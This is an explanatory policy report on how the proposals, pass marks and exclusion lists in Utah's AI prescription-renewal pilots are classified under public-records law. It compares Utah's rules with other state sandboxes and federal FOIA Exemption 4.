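# Public access to the safety standards in AI pilots: company proposals, protected records and disclosure rules

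## What does a company submit to enter an AI pilot, and who else needs to read it?

In an AI pilot, a government body allows and supervises the use of an AI system on real people for a limited time. The system might renew prescriptions, recommend treatment for acne or drive a taxi. To get permission, a company gives the government a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and the plan for testing it. Governments often keep all or part of these proposals confidential because they contain commercial information. But the proposal can be the only document that sets out how well the system has to perform and when it has to stop.

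Many AI pilots take place inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme that relaxes or adapts rules for chosen companies for a limited time so that the regulator can learn from the result. The United Kingdom launched the first in 2015, for financial technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes worldwide for data, AI or technology, including 31 national programmes that focus on AI. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox.

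Utah was the first US state to run a sandbox for AI. Its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) in 2024 to negotiate and supervise the state's pilots. Each pilot runs under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract with the company that sets out which rules the state relaxes and on what conditions. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field, most often the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), an agreement must specify the limits on the system's use, the safeguards, the relief from existing rules, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the Office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

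Prescription renewals, for example, normally need a licensed clinician's authorisation. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI system of Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, to authorise them for Utah residents. The Division forgoes enforcement over that one activity. Despite its title, the document is a signed contract, with signatures from October 2025. Doctronic's proposal forms Schedule B of the contract, and the company must follow the proposal's safety protocols.

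Whether outsiders can read such a rulebook depends on public-records law, which lets anyone see documents a government holds unless an exemption applies. Utah's law is the Government Records Access and Management Act (GRAMA). Under *Access to Records*, the part of GRAMA in the Utah Code that sets out the basic right, anyone may inspect a public record free of charge, and a record is public unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. Hunt, Riter and Anderson explain in *Open Government Guide* (2025) that this right does not cover records classed as "private", "controlled" or "protected". The protected class is the one that matters for company proposals, and the general public can see those records only if a legal test or an appeal allows it.

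### From first conversation to signed agreement

The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for companies with health-care products:

1. The company and the Office talk informally. Nobody submits documents yet.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages, which the Office reviews internally.
3. The two sides meet to discuss it, and the Office brings in the relevant government agencies.
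4. The company submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, on the product's clinical scope, its technical basis, the roll-out and the management of risk. Office staff review it first and then send it to outside reviewers.
5. The two sides meet again to go through the findings. The Office may ask for revisions, and most applicants go through several rounds.
6. The company provides a demonstration or a test environment, along with its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy. If the product uses generative AI, it also hands over a list of test cases from its own red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make the system fail.
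7. The two sides negotiate the agreement and its two schedules. Schedule A explains the regulatory relief. Schedule B is the extended proposal, minus anything confidential.
8. The parties sign, and the product can go live under the agreement's terms.

For the short proposal, the Office has a questionnaire, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, with six groups of questions:

- The company: its profile and mission, when it started, where it is based, and its track record with AI or health-care products.
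- The product: what it does, whom it serves, which vulnerable people could use it (minors or pregnant patients, for example), what a customer experiences from start to finish, and the expected effects on cost, access and equity.
- Feasibility: the company's expertise, funding and insurance, and any evidence that the product works, such as earlier testing or clearance from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
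- The relief: which Utah statutes get in the way, and what the company wants done about them.
- The pilot: its length and phases, the benchmarks for moving from one phase to the next, the indicators the company will monitor, the procedure for going back a phase if those indicators worsen or patients come to harm, and plans for sharing safety data with the Office and others, including the public and researchers.
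- Confidentiality: an optional written claim, with reasons, that parts of the submission are trade secrets or sensitive commercial information.

A safety standard first appears in the fifth group, as a suggestion from the company. The Office and the regulating agency must approve the benchmarks before anyone signs. But the Office does not require a yes to every item on its scoring rubric, and it generally accepts concrete commitments to build a safeguard later. A reader of a finished proposal therefore has to check which safeguards exist and which the company has only promised.

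The Office asks outside health professionals to assess a proposal's clinical safety and public-health benefit, unpaid, within about a week (*Call for Reviewers*, 2026). They usually give their assessment in a meeting with Office staff, and written comments are optional. The Office keeps their names confidential unless they ask for credit. It asks them to keep the proposal confidential until there is a final agreement, or indefinitely if there never is one. A week is not much time for a volunteer to review a 50-page clinical protocol, but the Office also takes proposals to a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board and plans to have third-party evaluators vet new ones.

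The red-teaming list deserves more attention than its place in step six suggests. The Office wants each test case to include the desired outcome. For example, a case might describe a patient who mentions a pregnancy halfway through a renewal, and the desired outcome would be for the system to stop and call a clinician. A reader would learn more about how the system should behave from a few hundred entries like that than from most of the prose in a proposal. The Office promises to publish the agreement and both schedules, but the list is not part of either schedule.

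### What counts as a safety standard

A safety standard is a condition an AI system must meet to start, continue or advance in a pilot. There are five types, and Legion Health's pilot of an AI system that renews psychiatric prescriptions has an example of each. The details come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the pilot agreement.

- A measure names what somebody will count. Legion's main one is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician reaches the same decision as the AI system.
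- A pass mark is the value the measure has to reach. For Legion's first 250 requests, the agreement rate must be above 98%.
- An exclusion puts something out of bounds. Legion's system may not renew controlled substances, the drugs whose supply the law restricts most tightly.
- A handover rule tells the system when to give the case to a human. Signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy trigger one, and so does a request from the patient.
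- A condition for advancing sets what has to happen before supervision loosens. A physician reviews each of Legion's first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and only after the system reaches the pass mark do physicians switch to checking afterwards.

Doctronic's proposal lists the agreement rate among its benchmarks but gives no pass mark, so readers can tell what the physicians will count but not what result would hold the pilot back. Legion must score above 98% on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Its next stage covers 1,000 requests with a pass mark above 99%, which allows at most nine.

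An overall rate of agreement between the AI system and doctors combines two kinds of error with different consequences. If the system approves a renewal that a doctor would have refused, the patient may take a harmful drug, whereas if it denies one that a doctor would have approved, the patient probably just has to make an appointment. It helps that Doctronic's monthly reports have to give separate rates for approvals and denials. Doctors also disagree with each other. Suppose two physicians who review the same requests differ on 3% of them. A 98% pass mark would then require the system to agree with a doctor more often than another doctor does, and missing it might be weak evidence about safety. The Office therefore expects companies to publish the AI system's disagreement rate next to a measured rate for pairs of humans.

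### Where the standard is written down

A pilot produces five kinds of document, and all of them can contain at least part of a safety standard.

| Document | Who writes it | What it can contain | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The company | Every type of standard, as the company proposes it | The Office, agencies, boards and reviewers; the public gets a redacted version if the parties sign |
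| Signed agreement | The Office, the agency and the company | The binding standard, including the list of permitted drugs (the formulary) | The public |
| Periodic reports | The company | Results on each measure, and sometimes the pass mark | The Office every month and quarter; the public in a shorter quarterly version |
| Outside evaluations | Clinicians and independent auditors | Criticism of the standard, or a check on the company's figures | The Office |
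| Final report | The company | Incidents, complaints and an account of how the pilot went | The Office |

The proposal can be both a protected record and part of a public contract. On its *Contact Us* page, which includes the application form, the Office tells companies that it treats application materials as protected records. It also promises to post the final extended proposal, after redaction, with the agreement. The public can then read that version while the application file stays closed. If the application fails, there is no agreement, so the proposal is not posted this way.

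Signed agreements are the safest place to look because contracts that a government body enters into are normally public under the Utah Code's *Classification*, the part of GRAMA that sorts records into classes. Final audit reports are normally public too, although an exemption can still restrict access to part of either.

The periodic reports are harder to judge. The Office expects each quarterly report to come with a public report or announcement that gives the current phase, the dates the pilot moved between phases, the benchmark results that triggered each move, and a general description of the cases where a human disagreed with the AI system. These details are useful, but they don't include the threshold for advancing. Someone who reads that a pilot advanced with 98.8% agreement still needs the pilot agreement or the proposal to find out whether the threshold was 98% or 90%.

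An outside evaluation may not produce a document. GRAMA does not require an agency to create a record in response to a request, so if a reviewer gave an opinion in a meeting and nobody took notes, the agency has nothing to release.

Doctronic must submit a final report, or exit report, to the Office within 30 days after its agreement ends, including any incidents of harm, legal action and complaints. By then, the patients in the pilot have already relied on the system. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that regulators elsewhere sometimes publish what they learned from a sandbox and sometimes share it only within government.

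### Who would use it

Patients have the most at stake but get rather little information. Before a renewal, Doctronic has to tell users who the company is, that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data, and where to complain. The agreement's list of required disclosures does not include the pass mark or the results so far. Most patients would not study a table of agreement rates, but the exclusions and handover rules would be more useful to them. A patient who knows that a new side effect should have sent the case to a doctor can recognise a failure and report it.

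Pharmacists are the last check before the patient gets the drug. In the Doctronic pilot, they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of the company's physicians. To do this well, they need the formulary and the limits on repeat renewals. Without them, they cannot tell whether the system is allowed to handle a request.

Licensing boards have to decide whether the supervision is good enough. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, the Office asked members to help assess the current pilots and evaluate about 40 new proposals. Board members can see proposals before the public does. In April 2026, the board called for AI prescription renewals to be suspended pending further review, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supports that call.

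Legislators decide whether to make a temporary exception permanent. The Office reports to a legislative committee every year before November 30, and a company can use its own annual report to ask for a change in the law. A legislator who hears that a pilot met all its benchmarks should want to know how demanding those benchmarks were and who proposed them.

Researchers can test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If a system handles 250 cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis of Doctronic's pilot, published in the journal *JAMA Health Forum*, that found meaningful guardrails but limited evidence from before deployment.

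Journalists would mostly compare what a company promised with what it later reported, so they need both documents. If either is missing from the Office's website, they can file a GRAMA request.

Companies ask for confidentiality because competitors may read what they submit, and some parts would help a competitor more than others. A rival who learns that Legion needs 98% agreement finds out what the regulator will accept, but could probably have guessed something close. Getting the company's system design or full set of test cases could let a rival skip months of work that the company paid for.

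## How does a company's submission become a protected record?

In the United States, three kinds of rule determine whether the public can read what a company gives a regulator. Under GRAMA, the company must claim confidentiality and the agency must test the claim. Some other sandboxes have a blanket exemption, a statute that closes every application regardless of its contents. Federal agencies apply Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, where the outcome now depends mostly on how the company itself treats the information.

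A 40-page proposal might describe how an AI system works internally, include a page of revenue forecasts and list the medicines the system must never renew. A competitor would want the design, an investor the forecasts, and a patient or pharmacist the list.

### Utah: the company claims and the agency tests

Section 63G-2-305 of the Utah Code lists the records that an agency may protect. The two subsections that matter most for company proposals are subsection (1), which covers trade secrets, and subsection (2), which covers other commercial information. The current text took effect on 6 May 2026 through the Utah Legislature's *Judicial Conduct Commission Amendments* (2026), a bill mostly about complaints against judges. The bill did not change either subsection.

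A submission goes through the following steps:

1. The company hands over the record together with a written claim of business confidentiality and a concise statement of its reasons. This comes from section 63G-2-309, which Counsel Stack's *Confidentiality claims* (2026) reproduces.
2. The agency classifies the record, either straight away or later. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Duty to evaluate records and make designations, classifications, and annotations*, it does not have to decide until somebody asks for the record, and it can change the classification at any time.
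3. When a request arrives, the agency checks the record against the legal test and releases all of it, part of it or none of it.
4. If the agency wants to release something that the company claimed, it has to notify the company. It must then hold the record back until the time for appeals runs out or the appeals end, unless the company gives up its claim by not contesting the release.
5. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal.

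The Utah Legislature's *Government Records Management Amendments* (2025) sets out the details of step four, which favour the company. A decision to withhold a record takes effect at once, while a decision to release it takes effect only after a delay. But a company that claims confidentiality must defend and indemnify the agency against any claims that result from withholding the record, so a company that marks everything confidential takes on some legal risk for all of it.

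The statute requires notice to the company when the agency classifies its record as public or decides to release it. The Utah Attorney General's Office's one-page summary, *Government Records Access and Management Act*, instead describes a notice that the agency has classified the record as protected, so the statute is the better guide to when a company will hear from the agency.

### What the agency has to find

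For a trade secret, the agency asks whether the information fits the legal definition and whether the company filed its claim. According to the Attorney General's summary, a trade secret is information, such as a formula, program, method or process, that has independent economic value because other people do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

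The test for other commercial information is longer. All of the following must be true:

- **Type and source.** The information is commercial, or it is financial information that does not concern an individual, and the agency obtained it from a "person", a term that includes companies.
- **Harm.** Disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause the company unfair competitive injury, or it would impair the agency's ability to obtain necessary information in the future. Either one is enough.
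- **Weighing of interests.** The company's interest in preventing access is greater than the public's interest in getting it. If the two are equal, the information does not qualify.
- **Claim.** The company filed the written claim and the reasons.

The injury has to be unfair as well as competitive. Most people would call it unfair for a rival to copy a design that took two years to build. A company also suffers a competitive injury when customers leave because they learn that its system skips a check that competing systems make, but it is hard to see what is unfair about that.

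It is hard to show that disclosure would reduce the information the agency receives in future, though easy to claim it. A company that wants relief from a rule has to tell the Office enough to get it, and the Office can reject a proposal that lacks detail. But pilots are voluntary, so a company worried about disclosure might stay away, or might write a vaguer proposal and give the useful detail by phone. The wording is also stricter than it is for competitive injury, because disclosure "would" have to impair future collection, while a reasonable expectation of competitive injury is enough.

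In the example, the revenue forecasts probably pass the test, because a rival could use them and the public has little need for them. The list of forbidden medicines is less likely to pass, because patients and pharmacists have an obvious interest in it and the company would have to show that its own interest is greater. The internal design would probably qualify as a trade secret, for which the company does not have to show that its interest is greater.

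That difference gives companies a good reason to use the trade-secret label as widely as they can. But under the Utah Legislature's *Appeals*, the agency's chief administrative officer can order the release of even a properly protected record if the interests in favour of access are at least as strong as those against it.

### What "properly classified" adds

Records on GRAMA's list are "protected if properly classified by a governmental entity". A proposal that contains a trade secret therefore becomes a protected record only if the agency classifies it as one. The company's claim is not enough, even if it is true. Nor does the agency's classification protect a record that fails GRAMA's test.

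The Utah Legislature's *Government Records Classification Amendments* (2026) defines classifying as determining the status of a record series, a record, or "information within a record", so an agency can protect one paragraph of a proposal and leave the rest public. Section 63G-2-308 requires the agency to release the parts that a requester may see, as long as they are intelligible without the rest. In the example, the agency would have to release the list of medicines even if it blacked out the design and the forecasts, unless the list qualified for protection separately.

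Ordinary Utah contracting already works like this. *Claim of Business Confidentiality* (2020), a form from a school's solicitation, requires bidders to tick the types of information they want to protect and give a reason. According to the form, they cannot mark an entire proposal as protected, and prices will be public. This is only one institution's form, but it shows that asking bidders to be specific is not an unusual burden.

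Agencies also label whole groups of records, which is easily confused with classification. Wilson (2025), in *What’s the difference between designation and classification*, explains for the state archives that an agency "designates" a record series based on a representative sample. The Office could, for instance, designate pilot applications as a series that is mostly protected. Requesters would then know what to expect, but the designation would not determine whether a particular application, or a single page of it, meets the test.

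The Utah Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Deseret News v. Salt Lake County*, where a newspaper had requested an investigative report on alleged sexual harassment in a county office. The county refused, and a lower court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in an opinion by Nehring (2008). In its training slides, *ULCT GRAMA and the News Media 2017* (2017), the law firm Parr Brown draws two lessons from the case that apply equally to AI pilots: a default classification deserves no deference on review, and the reviewer has to consider whether facts have changed, including whether the information is already public.

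The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites Utah case law that requires the agency to justify withholding a record, and quotes the *Deseret News* ruling, which favors disclosure when the competing interests have equal weight. A requester who hasn't seen a closed proposal could hardly prove that it contains no trade secrets, so putting the burden of proof on requesters would defeat most requests.

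### Blanket exemptions: the legislature decides in advance

Arizona has a much simpler rule for its sandbox, which the state attorney general runs and which began with financial technology. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Records; disclosure; evidentiary effect*, records that the attorney general receives or obtains in running the programme are not public records. The company doesn't have to file a claim or show harm, and nobody weighs the public interest. A rule like this would keep all three parts of the example proposal out of the public record, including the list of medicines.

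The Arizona records are closed to the public, but the attorney general may share them with state and federal agencies, foreign authorities that supervise the company, a grand jury that issues a subpoena, and the state auditor general. The statute also forbids a company to cite the results of an official examination in anything it sends to customers. This presumably stops companies from advertising a good result as a state endorsement. It also prevents customers from learning about a bad result by asking the company.

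Utah has its own example in its general regulatory sandbox, which is older than the AI programme and open to businesses in many fields. In 2022, a Salt Lake Tribune columnist asked the state for its records. Gehrke, in *Utah’s regulatory ‘sandbox’ is more like a black box*, reported what came back:

- Two companies had applied, and the state had approved neither.
- The applications were exempt from disclosure, so the state would not name the companies or the rules they wanted to avoid.
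- The reviews by the responsible state agencies were closed as well.
- The advisory commission that recommended approval or denial was exempt from the open-meetings law, so its agendas and minutes were also unavailable.

Under the state's interpretation, the public would learn about a waiver only after the parties had signed the agreement. But a trade association for title companies had already written to the governor to oppose a waiver it believed Homie Title was seeking. It based that belief on information from the head of the economic development office. A competitor could therefore learn enough to object before the public knew who had applied. The state House had just passed a bill to open the commission's meetings except as needed to protect proprietary information.

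The Florida Senate's *An act relating to public records and meetings* (2023) proposed something between a blanket rule and a test. It would keep confidential any information in an application that the sandbox office "reasonably believes" could cause the applicant economic harm. Everything else would stay under the state's normal public-records law, and the office could publish a summary of the product. The bill was a companion to one for a general sandbox and would take effect only if that bill became law.

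This is a low bar, because the economic harm does not have to be unfair or even competitive. If publishing a safety record would put customers off, that could harm the applicant economically, and the office would have to keep the record closed. The bill also listed as confidential the information needed for the company's later reports, and it closed the parts of committee meetings where members discussed protected information. In the bill's favour, the exemption would expire in October 2028 unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it.

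The bill justified secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could injure companies in the marketplace and that, without protection, "innovators might elect to establish their business in another state". This is a reasonable worry for a state that wants to attract companies, but other states can have the same worry. If they all act on it, they will have more secrecy than any of them would need if the others disclosed.

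The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, set up a sandbox for testing AI systems, run by the state's Department of Information Resources. Applicants must describe the system, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they will limit any harm during the test. Participants then report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The department must keep confidential the intellectual property, trade secrets and "other sensitive information" it obtains through the programme.

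The last category is the difficult one because "sensitive" could mean almost anything a company would prefer to keep private. Texas's general public-records law, by contrast, protects commercial information only on specific factual evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, and an agency that wants to withhold a record usually has to ask the state attorney general for a ruling. A narrow reading of the sandbox clause would leave most of a safety plan open to request, while a broad reading would come close to Arizona's rule.

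Blanket exemptions are defensible. A start-up knows what will be protected before it submits anything, and a small office does not have to argue over individual paragraphs. Companies may also be more candid about weaknesses in their systems. The drawback is that nobody has to ask whether disclosing a particular fact would hurt the company, so a list of forbidden medicines gets the same protection as source code.

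### Federal agencies: how does the company treat the information?

Exemption 4 applies when a company gives information to a federal agency such as the FDA. It covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that comes from a person and is privileged or confidential. For 45 years, most of the argument was about what "confidential" meant.

In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information was confidential if disclosing it was likely either to impair the government's ability to get necessary information in the future or to substantially harm the company's competitive position. These two harms closely resemble those in Utah's test. Other federal courts adopted the rule, and agencies and companies got used to arguing about markets and competitors.

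The Supreme Court ended this in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in through the federal food-stamp programme. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. A trial court heard evidence about the grocery business, found that disclosure would not cause substantial competitive harm, and ordered the department to release the amounts. The Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took the case to the Supreme Court and won six to three.

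The majority said the competitive-harm test had no basis in the statute's text and returned to the ordinary meaning of "confidential". Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters on this point, would have kept a requirement that disclosure genuinely harm the owner's economic or business interests.

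This means a company no longer has to explain how a rival would use the list of forbidden medicines, only that it normally keeps such lists private. Unlike Utah's rules, Exemption 4 also has no step in which the agency weighs the public's interest in the information. If the list meets the definition of confidential commercial information, its value to patients does not count against the exemption.

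The agency has some influence over whether a submission is protected, through what it says when it collects the information. Under the Justice Department's guidance after *Argus Leader*, an assurance of privacy can be implied, but it also matters whether the government indicated at the time that it would publish the information. A later claim of confidentiality would therefore be much harder to make if the agency had told applicants from the start that their exclusions and pass marks would be public.

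The "foreseeable harm" requirement, which Congress added to the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, now limits what *Argus Leader* allows. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment is older than the decision, but the Court did not have to apply it because it covers only requests made after it became law, and the newspaper had filed its request in 2011.

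Since then, courts have disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a federal court in California held that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view, the requirement adds almost nothing, because any disclosure destroys confidentiality. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection* (2019), a federal court in Washington, D.C., instead required the agency to explain how disclosure would genuinely harm the company's economic or business interests.

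A federal appeals court in New York took a position closer to the Washington view in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). The FDA had redacted parts of the records a journalist requested on the approval of a muscular dystrophy drug. The court held that the harm from disclosure must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. It upheld the redactions because the company had explained how competitors could use the information to develop their own drugs. At least where courts follow *Seife*, the agency must therefore connect disclosure to some commercial damage, but a detailed statement from the company can be enough.

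Companies get a chance to object before a federal agency releases information they have marked as confidential. As in Utah, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

### Can a contract promise protection in advance?

In the reporting section of its agreement with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promised that it "will classify Participant's application for regulatory mitigation as a protected record" under section 63G-2-305.

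The clause leaves out most of what the statute requires. It does not identify which ground for protection applies, although the Utah Legislature's *Protected records*, in the version in force from November 2025 to May 2026, lists more than 60. It does not mention a claim of business confidentiality or any reasons from Doctronic. It also covers the whole application, without distinguishing a trade secret from a rule for calling a doctor.

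The Office has a reasonable defence. GRAMA allows an agency to classify a record at any time, so the Office did not have to wait for a request. It had the proposal by the time the parties signed in October 2025 and could already have weighed the interests. Doctronic may have filed a claim with its application, as the Office invites applicants to do. The words "in accordance with" can also mean that the Office will protect what the statute allows and nothing more, in which case the clause only tells Doctronic how the Office expects to handle the file.

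There is also a practical argument for such promises. A regulator needs to hear about a company's failures, but the company may describe them less frankly if it expects its proposal to become public. GRAMA reflects this concern by counting harm to future information-gathering as a reason for protection.

The objections are stronger if the clause protects the whole application whatever the test would show, as it appears to. A promise cannot replace a missing claim, because the statute requires a claim to protect either trade secrets or commercial information. The Office and Doctronic also cannot agree between themselves that the company's interest is greater than the public's, because the public is not a party to the contract and the Office has to weigh the two interests. Under *Deseret News*, a reviewer would owe no deference to a classification that the Office had applied by default.

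In *Washington Post v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let an agency make documents exempt simply by promising confidentiality, since agencies could then avoid the disclosure law whenever they liked. *Argus Leader* later gave assurances of privacy a larger role under Exemption 4, but an assurance still helps only with information that is commercial and that the company actually keeps private. Neither case binds a Utah court interpreting GRAMA, but the reasoning in *Washington Post* fits the Utah statute well because GRAMA makes protection depend on proper classification and not on what the agency promised.

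The agreement also supports the narrower reading. Just before the promise, it states that the Office's confidentiality obligations must comply with GRAMA and that the agreement, which includes the proposal as Schedule B, may be subject to public disclosure. Once the Office has published a passage in Schedule B, Doctronic can no longer claim it is secret. In practice, the promise matters most for material kept out of Schedule B, such as redacted passages and earlier versions of the proposal.

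Subsection (6) of GRAMA's list might also support keeping a proposal secret for a limited time. It protects records whose release would harm government purchasing or give an unfair advantage to someone seeking an agreement with the government. Once everyone has signed, the subsection no longer restricts access to the proposal, although trade secrets and commercial information can still be protected separately. It is unclear whether the subsection applies to AI pilots, because much of its wording concerns purchasing and Utah is not buying anything from Doctronic. If it does apply, the Office has a good reason to keep a proposal closed during negotiations, but a much weaker one afterwards.

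The contract probably cannot settle whether the application is protected, but it can commit the Office to starting from the position that it is. A records officer who finds the promise in the file will probably refuse a request for the application, and the requester will then have to appeal to get the statutory test applied. The Office could avoid much of this problem by promising to protect only the passages for which the company has filed a claim that meets the test.

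The table compares the rules, including what each one requires for the parts of a document that would do no harm if released.

| Rule | Who decides | On what test | Must the agency still release parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMA, trade secrets | The agency, subject to appeal | The information meets the definition and the company filed a claim with reasons | Yes, if the remaining parts are intelligible |
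| GRAMA, commercial information | The agency, subject to appeal | Unfair competitive injury or impaired collection, a company interest greater than the public's, and a filed claim | Yes, if the remaining parts are intelligible |
| Utah's general sandbox, as the state applied it in 2022 | The legislature, in advance | None for applications | No; the first disclosure comes with the signed agreement |
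| Arizona's sandbox | The legislature, in advance | None; the rule covers all records submitted or obtained | No; only listed public bodies may receive them |
| Florida's 2023 bill | The sandbox office | A reasonable belief that the information could cause the applicant economic harm | Yes; information outside the exemption stays under the public-records law |
| Texas's AI sandbox | The department, usually with a ruling from the attorney general if someone requests the record | Intellectual property, trade secrets or "other sensitive information" | Probably; the clause covers types of information and not whole applications |
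| Federal Exemption 4 | The federal agency, subject to review by a court | A trade secret, or commercial information that the company keeps private, plus foreseeable harm unless another law prohibits release | Yes, if the agency can reasonably separate them |
| The clause in Doctronic's agreement | The Office, by promise | The clause refers to section 63G-2-305 but names no ground | The clause does not mention parts; GRAMA's duty to release them still applies |

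## What has Utah published about its AI pilots, and what has it kept back?

Anyone can read Doctronic's proposal on the Office's website, even though it is part of a contract that contains the promise to protect the company's application. The proposal describes how the AI system handles a renewal, how physicians will check it and which drugs it may renew, but it does not give the pass marks the system has to meet. The pilot has produced results, but there is no public pass mark to compare them with. Legion Health's published terms for another Utah prescription pilot do include pass marks, but Legion was still planning that pilot in early December 2026 and had no results.

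The parties signed the Doctronic contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients may already have been using the system by then. Deseret News (2026) reported that it went live in December, though some later coverage puts the launch in January. The contract barred Doctronic from mentioning the agreement in advertising, media or promotional material without the Office's written approval, so the Office had a lot of control over when the public heard about it.

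The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since relaxed that rule in its contract with Nolla Health, whose AI system treats acne. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company make public statements as long as they do not imply that the state endorses the product.

### What the Doctronic proposal discloses

The contract gives no reason for attaching a proposal that the Office had apparently promised to protect. The closest thing to an explanation is a general remark on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that disclosing documents supports the Office's commitment to transparency and accountability. The Office does not mention the promise there.

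The proposal, which is ten pages long, takes the reader through a renewal:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to the patient.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, for a more recent version. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
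4. The system asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI system.

This is enough for a doctor to criticise the design. For instance, the photo and the Surescripts check show what somebody prescribed, but most of the medical history comes from the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public *Policy Memorandum* (2026) evaluates the closely related question of whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing electronic health record.

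The proposal also divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

Schedule C of the contract, the formulary, lists 192 entries and the conditions each one treats. The entries range from vitamin C to the blood thinner apixaban. This is the most precise safety standard in the file, because a drug is either on the list or not, which a pharmacist can check in a minute.

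The measures are much less precise. The proposal names seven:

- the share of requests the AI system approves
- the agreement rate with physicians
- the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's computer successfully
- how often patients ask for a physician
- how often pharmacists ask for a physician
- patient satisfaction
- the time from request to pharmacy

None of these measures has a target, and only the agreement rate and the two rates of requests for a physician are much use for judging safety. It isn't clear whether a higher or lower approval rate is better. A high rate could mean that most patients had simple cases, or that the system approves too easily.

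The proposal also leaves out details of when a patient must be handed over to a clinician. A case goes to a physician when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the proposal does not give the thresholds. Patients are allowed only a "limited number" of renewals before they must see a clinician, but the proposal does not give the number. By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's agreement lists the triggers for a handover, such as pregnancy or signs of mania, so a patient could notice if the system ignored one.

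The proposal's evidence does not fill these gaps. Its main study, co-written by both of Doctronic's founders, compared the company's system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or online visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure drug, and the proposal has no comparable figures for renewals.

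### What a pass mark can show

Legion's two pass marks allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. But the agreement rate in a sample can differ from the system's true rate, which is the rate over a very large number of similar cases. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for a system that only just passes, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result. The intervals are calculated using the exact binomial method.

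| Legion's stage | Most disagreements allowed | Observed agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | 4 | 98.4% | 96.0% to 99.6% |
| Next 1,000 requests | 9 | 99.1% | 98.3% to 99.6% |

A system could pass the first stage even if physicians would disagree with one in 25 of its decisions in the long run. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 99% would have about an 11% chance of failing. Any test on 250 cases has this limitation. Legion's second stage greatly reduces the problem, because the 97% system would have practically no chance of getting through 1,000 requests with nine disagreements or fewer. But the physicians in that stage review each case after the prescription has gone out.

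These calculations assume that the cases are independent and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. If the disagreements cluster in one drug or one kind of patient, the average could look fine while that group does badly.

Serious harm needs a separate calculation because it is much rarer than disagreement. If the true risk per patient is *p*, the chance that none of 250 patients suffers serious harm is (1 − *p*)^250. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the risk, at 95% confidence, of about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. If all 1,250 patients in the first two stages were unharmed, the limit would fall to about one in 420. A company would need roughly 3,000 cases without serious harm to rule out a risk of one in 1,000 at the same confidence level, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000.

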